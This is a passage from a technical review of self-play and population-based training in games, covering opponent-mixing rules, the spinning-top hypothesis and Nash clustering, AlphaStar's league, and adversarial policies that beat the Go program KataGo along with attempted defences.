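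A newer, related program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans at Barrage Stratego, the game in which Pipeline PSRO had beaten only fairly weak programs. The newer program is far stronger, but the difference cannot all be due to self-play, because it also searches ahead before each move.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether self-play at scale needs a pool of past opponents. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Their agent trained only against its current self, using PPO with an entropy bonus and a reward based only on the final result. After a week of training on four GPUs, it topped the public ranking in ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

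This shows that superhuman play in that game doesn't require a pool of opponents. A pool might still help, but the team didn't test this by training a second agent with a pool and the same compute. Self-play supplied the opponents, but the researchers had to design a curriculum of easier maps. A beginner almost never captures a distant base by chance, so they started training with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages.

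### Remembering old strategies without storing them

A uniform magnet, which pulls agents towards random play, works poorly in games where most options are terrible. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of rock-paper-scissors where players must walk across a grid to the square for rock, paper or scissors. Players who don't arrive in time forfeit, which is worse than losing. Most possible walks end in a forfeit, so the magnet pulls agents towards forfeiting. When the pull was weak enough for agents to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to keep them mixing between the three options, and they settled near a single one.

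The team's alternative uses a moving average of the network's own past weights as the magnet. As the agent learns not to forfeit, the magnet also forfeits less, so the pull can stay strong. In the walking game, this method converged within 2 million steps, whereas a uniform magnet with a steadily weakening pull made no progress for about 7 million. On ordinary rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the two methods ended with about the same performance, which supports the idea that bad options caused the difference in the walking game.

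The moving average also retains traces of the agent's earlier strategies, so it partly serves the purpose of a population. Straka and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used an average of the weights to play. After the first few thousand rounds of training, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of games. They suggest that it can still handle opponents that the latest network no longer meets.

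However, a network with averaged weights does not generally play like a mixture of the old networks, and nobody can recover a particular old opponent from it to train against. A stored population allows that but requires more evaluation games. By the formula in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, adding a hundredth agent for each of two players takes almost 200,000 evaluation games at 1,000 per pairing, while training a best response takes around 10,000 games. The paper proposes keeping only a small window of agents and discarding a weak one whenever a new one is added.

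### Opponent-mixing rules found by AlphaEvolve

If population methods are behind partly because their rules are poor, better rules might close the gap. Li and colleagues tested the simplified rule they extracted from AlphaEvolve's search, described in the previous section, and the more complicated original. They compared both with five existing rules: uniform response, Nash response, AlphaRank (a ranking based on evolutionary dynamics), projected replicator dynamics and regret matching. Against those five, each new rule had the lowest exploitability on 12 of 18 games.

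The simplified rule is a form of regret matching, which gives an option more weight the more a player regrets not having used it. Suppose three agents have ratings of 3, 2 and 0, and each result is the difference in ratings. Whatever mixture they face, their results differ from the population average by 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, so the rule gives them weights of 80, 20 and 0 percent. Nash response would give all the weight to the best agent, and uniform response would give each agent a third.

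In a purely cyclic population, the average that the rule subtracts is zero, which is also what any mixture earns against itself. The rule therefore reduces to ordinary regret matching, whose long-run average is a Nash equilibrium. So it behaves like Nash response when cycles dominate, but it also keeps some of the good runners-up when differences in skill dominate.

Li and colleagues ran a second search on CFR. After 1,000 rounds, the resulting algorithm had lower exploitability than seven human-designed versions on 15 of the 18 games, and a simplified form did so on 14. Its most important feature was leaving the first 500 rounds, when play is still erratic, out of the final average. That cutoff is half the length of the test, so it may work better in this test than in games generally.

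All these games have fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations, while the smallest game in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison has 6 million. Li and colleagues also left policy gradients out of their baselines. Their results show that people had not found the best rules for small games, but they don't show that better rules would let populations overtake self-play in large ones.

### Opponents written as programs

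In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write each best response as a Python program instead of training a neural network. The model receives the rules of the game and either the code or a description of the current opponents. In some versions it then revises the program based on the program's score, and in one version AlphaEvolve handles the revisions.

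In one test, agents played 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. Agents can score higher in this test by taking advantage of predictable opponents, an ability that exploitability doesn't measure. The table gives each agent's average net score per match and its loss to the opponent that beat it by the most.

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
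| Written programs, revised by AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Written programs, revised after losses | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Regret-minimising self-play agent | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| Language model that predicts every throw | 201.0 | 45.8 |

The language model's programs did far better than PSRO with neural networks. When the model wrote them in one attempt without information about opponents, the average score was 135.3, but the worst loss was 614.2. With descriptions of the opponents, the average was about the same, at 130.2, and the worst loss fell to 66.7. This is direct evidence that a population can make its members more robust, at least when a language model writes them.

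Even so, the self-play agent in the table beat both sets of written programs on both measures, so populations did not clearly win on a test that rewards exploiting weak opponents. The language model's training data probably also included material on rock-paper-scissors strategy. One of the model's best programs runs 32 predictors at once and follows whichever has recently been most accurate, much as the winners of the original competitions did.

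In the other test, 100 hands of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version won an average of 49.3 and lost at most 4.4. A near-perfect equilibrium strategy won 39.8 and lost nothing, and PSRO with neural networks won 13.3 and lost up to 58.4. The written programs were slightly less safe than the equilibrium strategy but won more against predictable players. But the test used only three opponents, and a program needs little variety to exploit two of them: a player that always calls and one that folds whenever it can. The third was the equilibrium strategy itself.

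## How long a curriculum a single game contains

However good a method is at finding new opponents, the length of its curriculum also depends on how many different strategies the game has at each skill level and how much room it has for improvement.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the games people enjoy have a common shape when all their strategies are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height shows how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. According to the hypothesis, the shape resembles a spinning top, with a point at the bottom, a very wide middle and a narrow top.

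The argument starts from the idea that people keep playing a game only if practice improves their results, so that experienced players usually beat beginners, and if there is room for different styles, such as chess openings that do well against some replies and badly against others. A clash of styles often decides games between average players, while games between the best players depend mostly on skill. There are few strategies at the very bottom of the skill range, because a player has to work at losing to everyone.

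If the hypothesis is right, a training method that starts with weak agents needs increasing variety at first, and then progressively less. The supply of usefully different opponents would also shrink as agents approach perfect play.

### Why games contain enormous cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain extremely long cycles. In the proof, players use their moves as a code. Choosing between two moves can send one bit of information, and choosing among eight can send three. A game is "n-bit communicative" if each player can send the other n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible.

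By the theorem, such a game contains every possible table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number). The proof constructs these strategies directly.

1. Write down any table of results for 2ⁿ imaginary strategies, and give each strategy its own n-bit code.
2. Have each strategy begin with moves that spell out its code. Both players then know which two strategies are playing.
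3. Have both strategies look up the result in the table.
4. Have them play a prearranged series of moves that leads to that result. They can do this because neither outcome has been ruled out yet.

A table in which each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that strategy 1 beats the last, gives a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, the first move settles the result, so the players can send no information. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough to encode any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, the board can be divided into two halves of 180 points, with the centre left empty. Each player fills one half and encodes a message in the order of the stones. There are 180! possible orders, or about 2^1094, so each player can send at least 1,000 bits. Either player can still resign at the end, so both results remain possible. Go therefore contains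 a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. In a video game that accepts 60 actions a second, players can send 36,000 bits through tiny movements in ten minutes.

Nobody would play these strategies seriously, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect them to be weak. The proof shows that each of them can be beaten, since every strategy in a cycle loses to another one in it. It does not show that they are weak, because it only specifies how they play against one another.

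The theorem also applies to tables without cycles. For example, Go contains a sequence of 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats all the earlier ones. An agent could move up this sequence for longer than any computer will ever run, beating all the earlier strategies at each step, but the only thing it would learn is when its opponent is due to resign.

To find out where the cycles are, the team repeated the calculation for tic-tac-toe players that look a fixed number of moves ahead. Once such a player can see the end of the game, its moves are settled and it can send no more information. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. This supports a narrow top, although the theorem gives only a minimum length, so longer cycles could exist.

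### Layers and Nash clusters

Suppose a game's strategies form layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles can then occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every current member. A population large enough to hold a whole layer cannot cycle within it forever, because a strategy that beats the whole layer must come from a higher one. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a population starting below the largest layer will reach the top if it is at least as large as that layer.

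Real games rarely divide so neatly, so the team introduced a looser grouping called Nash clustering. It finds the Nash equilibrium of the whole game and puts every strategy that the equilibrium plays with positive probability into the top cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process on the rest to form each next cluster, until no strategies remain.

For example, add a fourth option, chisel, to rock-paper-scissors. It beats rock by 0.5 but loses 1 to both paper and scissors.

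| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Chisel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chisel | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium is still an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, and chisel loses an average of 0.5 against it. Rock, paper and scissors therefore form the top cluster, and chisel is alone in the one below. A higher cluster is better as a group than a lower one, but one of its members can still lose to a strategy in the lower cluster, as rock does to chisel.

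The main theorem about clusters is that if a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a higher cluster. This is because the cluster's equilibrium mixture does not lose to any strategy in the same cluster or a lower one, whereas a strategy that beats every member of the cluster also beats any mixture of them.

The chisel game shows why it matters whether a population covers a whole cluster. Suppose the population is a single strategy, repeatedly replaced by the weakest strategy that beats it, where strength is the number of other strategies a strategy beats. Training starts with chisel, which is a whole cluster by itself, so its replacement has to come from a higher cluster and might be paper. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. But rock is only part of its cluster, and the weakest strategy that beats it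 is chisel, so training returns to where it began.

The guarantee covers one step at a time. After the population moves up, it may contain only part of the new cluster, and nothing then prevents it from falling back.

### The test on nine games

The team looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3-by-3 Hex, Go and Quoridor (a game of racing and blocking), each on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they built 2,000 players by running standard search programs with 40 settings and 50 random seeds per setting. Some players tried to lose. Removing players with identical results left an average of about 1,000 per game. For StarCraft II, the team used the results of 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

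In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends.

The team then simulated training with populations of different sizes. Each population started with the weakest players. At every step, the weakest player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, populations reached the best players in almost every experiment. In an artificial game decided entirely by Elo ratings, a population of one was enough, while in the disc game no population size prevented cycling.

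The critical size depends on the training rule as well as the game. The rule used here always chooses the weakest acceptable newcomer and does nothing to damp cycles, whereas the regularised self-play in the previous section can settle down without a stored population. The cluster theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because it requires the newcomer to beat every member of the population, and in these experiments it only had to win on average.

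Blotto did not have the spinning-top shape. Its clusters kept growing as strength increased, because a division of coins is equally good whichever area gets which share, and a player has to mix all the possible arrangements to be unpredictable. One version tested had ten coins and three areas, the same as one of the two games in which Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response in 2019. The method's success there is weak evidence that it would help in a game like chess, because variety in Blotto matters most among the strongest players, while strong chess players may need less variety than average ones.

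Kuhn poker's results resembled Blotto's. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games invented for research differ from games people play for fun, but hidden information could also explain the result. In every board game tested, both players can see the full state of the game, so a player can be unbeatable without randomising, whereas a good poker player has to bluff unpredictably. StarCraft does have hidden information, but its sample of agents was unusual.

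### Problems with the samples

Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour, so a sample of 1,000 covers almost none of them. A small sample can be informative if it is representative, but here the sampling method alone would probably have produced a spinning-top shape.

Many of the search players moved at random whenever their search did not reach the end of the game. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a player of this type that looks nine moves ahead never needs to move at random. All 50 seeds therefore produce the same player, and the team removed duplicates. Players that do not look ahead differ the most from one another, and they are likely to be of middling strength, between the players trying to win and those trying to lose. The procedure therefore generates the most variety at middling strength, whatever the game. The games without the spinning-top shape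 are not a good control, because the team did not use search players for them.

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the StarCraft sample. None of the AlphaStar agents tried to lose, so the lower part of the spinning-top shape should have been missing. It appeared anyway because later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which were never trained against them in return.

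The clustering method also affects the shape. When there are several equilibria, the team uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, which makes the clusters unique but can make them larger. In tic-tac-toe, for example, strategies that never lose all tie with one another, so this rule puts them all in the top cluster, while a different rule could remove them one at a time.

Better evidence comes from a small game the team invented, in which players take turns to flip a bit, leave it alone or end the game by stating its value. The game has only 161 strategies, so the team could include them all. The spinning-top shape appeared, with clusters of up to 40 strategies, although the theorem guarantees only payoff tables of four strategies.

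The team also generated random games by drawing each strategy's rating from a bell curve and adding a random advantage or disadvantage for each pairing. These games also looked like spinning tops, because most strategies had middling ratings and random advantages most often produced cycles among them. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it suggests that the shape might be common among games in general and have little to do with what people enjoy.

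### Evidence from human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion records of online chess games. They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700 in every year they studied. Simulated training converged when the population had at least 50 members, which is about the size of the largest clusters.

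The same range contains the most players, and many people complain of getting stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles might be one reason, since an improving player has to learn answers to many styles. But each rating group contains people with many styles, so a cycle among groups does not show which styles beat which.

Some of the cycles could also be due to chance. A player rated ten points higher than an opponent has an expected score of only about 0.03, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. After 100 games, the average score typically has an error of about 0.1, so the weaker side would score higher more than a third of the time. Several such reversals can form a cycle even if ratings alone determine the expected scores. Where two groups had no recorded games, the team filled in the result that their ratings predicted, and these predictions can never form a cycle by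 themselves. Such gaps are presumably most common at very high and very low ratings, which could make both ends look narrower than they are.

Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead of rating groups. They used 4.7 million games from a database of strong chess players and kept only pairs who had met many times. With more than 80 games per pair, the main pattern in the results was completely transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair, but they still judged it mostly transitive. These findings are compatible with a spinning-top shape, because strong players should be near the narrow end. They also indicate that apparent cycles in chess become less important as the data improve.

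*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the rating-group method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most cycles at middle ratings. It also reported a cycle among three successive agents from AlphaZero-style self-play, with win rates of 62, 54 and 63 percent. (The text names the same two agents for the first and last results, which must be a mistake.) Each pair played at least 100 games. A win rate over 100 games has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the 54 percent result could easily be due to chance.

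The same team trained a xiangqi program against an equilibrium mixture of its earlier versions. An opponent trained to exploit this program won 8 percent of its games, compared with 26 percent against the AlphaZero-style program. This suggests training against a population can help even in a game without hidden information. But the population-trained program was much stronger overall, so the comparison does not show how much of its robustness came from the choice of opponents.

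Records of human games offer some evidence that cycles are more common at middle skill levels, but none that people's strategies form cycles nearly as large as those in the theorem. The theorem's cycles are made up of strategies that encode messages in their moves.

### When a finite game runs out

Double oracle must eventually stop in any finite game because there are only finitely many new best responses to add. Suppose the game has N pure strategies, meaning strategies that never randomise, and each training step adds to the population an exact pure best response to the population's equilibrium mixture. Each addition must be new until that mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game, so training that starts from one strategy ends after at most N − 1 additions.

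The limit applies only to methods that keep their old agents and train against an equilibrium, so it does not cover uniform response or simple self-play. However, self-play must repeat an agent within N steps if its agents never randomise.

Some games reach the limit. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* describes one in which both players secretly choose a whole number below n. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. If the population contains only 0, the best response is 1. Once 1 is added, the equilibrium puts all its weight on 1, so the next addition is 2. Training adds one number at a time until it reaches n − 1, which nothing beats.

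If players choose their number by writing 30 binary digits, there are about a billion numbers. The rules are still very simple, but training that starts from 0 has to produce about a billion new agents. Each agent beats all its predecessors, so there are no cycles, but the agents learn only to choose the highest number, which a person would see immediately. A curriculum can therefore have a huge number of steps even when there is very little to learn.

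### Getting stronger forever without getting far

An infinite game, such as a functional-form game with continuous weights, has no such limit on new strategies. But an endless series of stronger agents can still make only limited progress.

Suppose the agents in generation t have a rating of 1 − 2^(−t), and the difference in ratings determines the result. Generation 0 has a rating of 0, generation 1 has 0.5 and generation 2 has 0.75. Every generation is stronger than all earlier ones, but no rating reaches 1. If ratings are measured in log odds, the win rates are as follows.

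| Generation | Rating | Win rate against previous generation | Win rate against generation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 56.2% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 0.969 | 50.8% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 50.02% | 73.1% |

The win rate against generation 0 never exceeds 73.11 percent, however long training continues. By generation 10, the improvement over the previous generation is so small that detecting it reliably would take many millions of games.

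In practice, training would stop much sooner. Balduzzi and colleagues' oracle requires a minimum improvement, ε. If ε is 0.01, fewer than 100 improvements are possible before the total reaches 1. More generally, if ratings have an upper limit, any fixed minimum improvement makes the curriculum finite.

Self-play in a cyclic game can produce new agents forever without making progress. With the step size used earlier, self-play at the edge of the disc game keeps circling but never returns to exactly the same point. Each new agent beats its predecessor, but all of them are equally exploitable.

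### Novelty that an observer can learn from

These examples would all count as open-ended under the modest 2019 definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter one, in which a system is open-ended for a particular observer if its products remain both novel and learnable to that observer.

To make this precise, suppose the observer has seen the first t products and uses them to predict a later product, T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of the prediction. The two conditions are:

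- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). In other words, there is always something even harder to predict further ahead.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because it stops surprising the observer once they have learned what static looks like. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels at random, the observer may always be surprised, but the sequence is not learnable because earlier channels don't help them predict the next one.

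Under this definition, a finite game cannot remain open-ended forever for any observer if the products are pure strategies. If the observer's prediction is fixed at time t, its error can take at most N values, because there are only N strategies. Once the future strategy with the largest error has appeared, no later strategy can have a larger one, so the novelty condition fails.

The infinite ratings example can pass the test, however. Suppose the products are the ratings and the observer always predicts that the latest rating will stay the same. The error is then ℓ(t, T) = 2^(−t) − 2^(−T). It increases as the observer predicts further ahead and decreases as the observer sees more history, so both conditions hold forever. The definition therefore does not require lasting progress. But an observer who worked out the formula would predict every rating exactly and find nothing novel.

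Hughes and colleagues intended the answer to depend on the observer. They consider AlphaGo open-ended for human experts because it found moves that professionals would rarely play, and people improved by studying those moves, but later versions still beat them. For an average player, the strongest versions may be too strange to learn from. An oracle that knows perfect play and tries to predict only how often each version would beat it finds none of them novel.

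A system can also be called open-ended up to some time limit, which suggests a reply to the argument that a finite game must eventually run out of new strategies. A curriculum that must end may still outlast any possible training budget. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies, and a computer that had added a billion a second since the Big Bang would have only about 4 × 10^26. The fact that Go and chess are finite is therefore no reason to expect training in them to run out of new strategies soon.

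But the number of strategies in a game is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Tic-tac-toe has more strategies than any computer could list, yet people run out of interesting things to learn from it in childhood. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* notes that double oracle methods usually reach strong play after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. So the useful part of a curriculum can be far shorter than the list of possible opponents. A better sign that there is more to learn is that a well-trained opponent can beat the current population by a substantial margin.

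A long run of novel and learnable strategies does not show that training has explored the whole game. As Hughes and colleagues point out, their definition does not guarantee coverage, so a system can keep surprising experts while missing strategies that an amateur could learn.

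## League training in practice, and what strong players failed to learn

The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and became far stronger than any human professional, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. In the same period, DeepMind built two large systems that trained populations of agents instead, and one of them included agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the others.

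### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a team game within Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the pixels on their own screen and the game's points, and every match took place on a new, randomly generated map. (The work appeared in *Science* in 2019.)

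Thirty agents learned at the same time by playing with and against one another. The system kept an Elo rating for each agent and usually matched agents of similar skill, because an uncertain result gives a stronger learning signal. All thirty kept changing, whereas PSRO's population grows by adding agents that have finished training.

A win or loss is a single piece of feedback on thousands of actions, so each agent also had its own internal reward. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and the internal reward set how much each event was worth to that agent. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's play to earn more internal reward, while an evolutionary process replaced agents that rarely won with copies of better ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate. The evolutionary process selected only for wins, so an agent that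 collected points without winning would eventually be replaced.

On maps new to both sides, a pair of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Some of this advantage came from aim and reflexes. The agents' shots hit 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people, and the agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in about half the time. They still won more often than people when researchers lowered their accuracy to a human level.

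Two professional game testers played a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, looking for ways to beat it, and won only 25 percent of games. This tests exploitability better than a tournament does, although two people can try only a limited number of ideas in twelve hours. A self-play agent with hand-tuned rewards never reached the level of strong human players. But the full system combined a population, evolved rewards and a new kind of memory, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the population contributed.

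### AlphaStar's three kinds of agent

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a program called AlphaStar in a league where twelve learning agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a shared pool of opponents. After 44 days the pool held almost 900 players.

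- **Main agents**, one per race, are the agents the team wanted to end up with. They spend 35 percent of their games on self-play and 50 percent on the whole pool of past players. The other 15 percent go to old main agents that they can no longer beat and to past main exploiters. They are never reset.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, try to beat the current main agents. When that is too hard to learn from, they sometimes practise on earlier versions. Once one wins more than 70 percent of its games against all three main agents, or runs out of time, it adds a copy to the pool and starts again from its initial weights.
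- **League exploiters**, two per race, look for strategies that beat everyone in the pool. Each time one adds a copy, it has a 25 percent chance of a reset.

An exploiter can specialise in one trick without being good at StarCraft in general. The main agents then face that trick in the pool until they learn to counter it. Oriol Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar learned to plug a gap in its defensive wall with a single unit, especially because the exploiters punished any imperfect wall.

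### Prioritised opponent sampling

The pool contains many players that a main agent beats nearly every time, and games against them teach it little. The league therefore uses prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers every candidate C. The team used two versions of f. The default is f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A usually loses to, and more strongly the larger p is. The alternative, f_var(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level. This is the quantity p(1 − p) from the Elo calculation in the introduction, so f_var picks opponents in proportion to the learning signal they would give under that model.

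The table shows how often an agent would meet each of four opponents.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Uniform | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 49% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 31% |

The choice between uniform sampling and f_hard matters most when few opponents exploit a weakness. Suppose an agent beats 99 members of a pool 90 percent of the time and loses to the hundredth 90 percent of the time. Uniform sampling assigns 1 percent of games to the hundredth member, while f_hard with p = 2 assigns 45 percent.

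Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to doing as well as possible against the worst opponent. For a fixed pool of opponents, a short calculation makes this exact. Let x_B be the agent's win rate against B. Training against B pushes the agent in the direction that raises x_B, and f_hard weights that push by (1 − x_B)^p. The weighted pushes add up to the direction that most quickly reduces Σ(1 − x_B)^(p+1), the sum of the agent's loss rates, each raised to the power p + 1. This sum is the total loss rate when p = 0, as in uniform sampling, and is dominated by the highest loss rate when p is large.

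Researchers have since used the rule outside games. *AgilePE* (2026) cites work that compared the rule with uniform sampling for drones that chase and evade each other.

### What each part contributed

The team removed parts of the league one at a time in a smaller experiment, with one map and Protoss on both sides.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
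| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the measure from the 2019 paper, applied here to all the agents each league had produced. Exploiters improved both the main agents and the population. The Elo figures may slightly favour the full league, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's training, and only the full league had practised against agents of that type.

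A second comparison used only main agents and varied the choice of opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

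Self-play produced nearly all the strength, and training against old opponents prevented forgetting. Ratings alone would have shown little benefit from the pool of old opponents, because the last two methods differed by only 21 points.

Human data had a larger effect than the choice of opponents. Every agent began by imitating people, from a collection of 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 percent of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, agents were also penalized for departing from the imitated play, and main agents were sometimes rewarded for following a build order taken from a human game. In the smaller experiment, an agent that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540. An agent with no human data reached 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent.

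Strong agents can fail to learn a new strategy because switching to it usually makes them play worse at first. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games if it starts building aircraft, until it learns to use them, and random exploration almost never finds the thousands of steps required. The league could refine and test strategies, but people had supplied many of them.

The final AlphaStar agents played anonymously on the official European server, with limits on how fast they could act. They won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top tier, with all three races, which put them above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not measure how easily repeat opponents could exploit the agents.

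### How far the league follows the theory of 2019

Vinyals and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues on the danger of cycles. Among the Protoss players in their pool, they counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. A cycle counted only if each player in it beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The equilibrium of the whole pool put most of its weight on recent players, which is good evidence that the main agents were not going in circles.

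League training uses the Nash equilibrium only to analyse the results, not to choose opponents. Its prioritised sampling favours opponents that beat an agent, which is the opposite of the approach in rectified Nash response. Each main agent had to play on the server alone, so no other agent could cover its weaknesses.

The use of human data is another departure. The penalty for leaving human play resembles the magnet in regularised self-play, with imitated human play as the reference strategy, so the league combined a population with regularisation, the main alternative to using a population. Resetting the exploiters also has no counterpart in the double oracle proof, because an exact best response doesn't depend on where the search for it began. In practice, a network tends to find responses close to what it already does, and a reset gives it a chance to find a different one.

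League training does not guarantee convergence. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium because each player responds to the average of all earlier strategies, but prioritised sampling does not use that average. The sum that f_hard reduces includes only players in the pool, so a strategy that no exploiter has found adds nothing to it, even if that strategy would beat the main agent badly.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

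KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions are superhuman with about 64 visits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it would not imitate its opponent. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, the adversary first played early versions of KataGo,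 then later ones, then later ones with more search.

The first attack was close to a technicality. The adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under computer Go scoring rules, which count stones that human players would treat as already dead. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo to stop it from passing too early, and repeated the adversary's training.

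The second attack works under any rules. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
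| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it has not learned to play Go well. This cycle includes the strongest program available, although cycles should be rare at that level according to the spinning-top account.

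Humans could also exploit the weakness, and other programs had it too. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games. The expert then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help, and won more than 90 percent of the games. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against four more Go programs. Earlier, Timbers and colleagues had trained a similar opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, and this opponent won 65 percent of games when the copy used 800 visits.

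### Attempts to close the gap

Since December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions with such rings already on the board. This worked against the original adversary, which soon lost nearly every game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others against new adversaries. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against the program and training the program against that adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

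They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Program's search | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | A "gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
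| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
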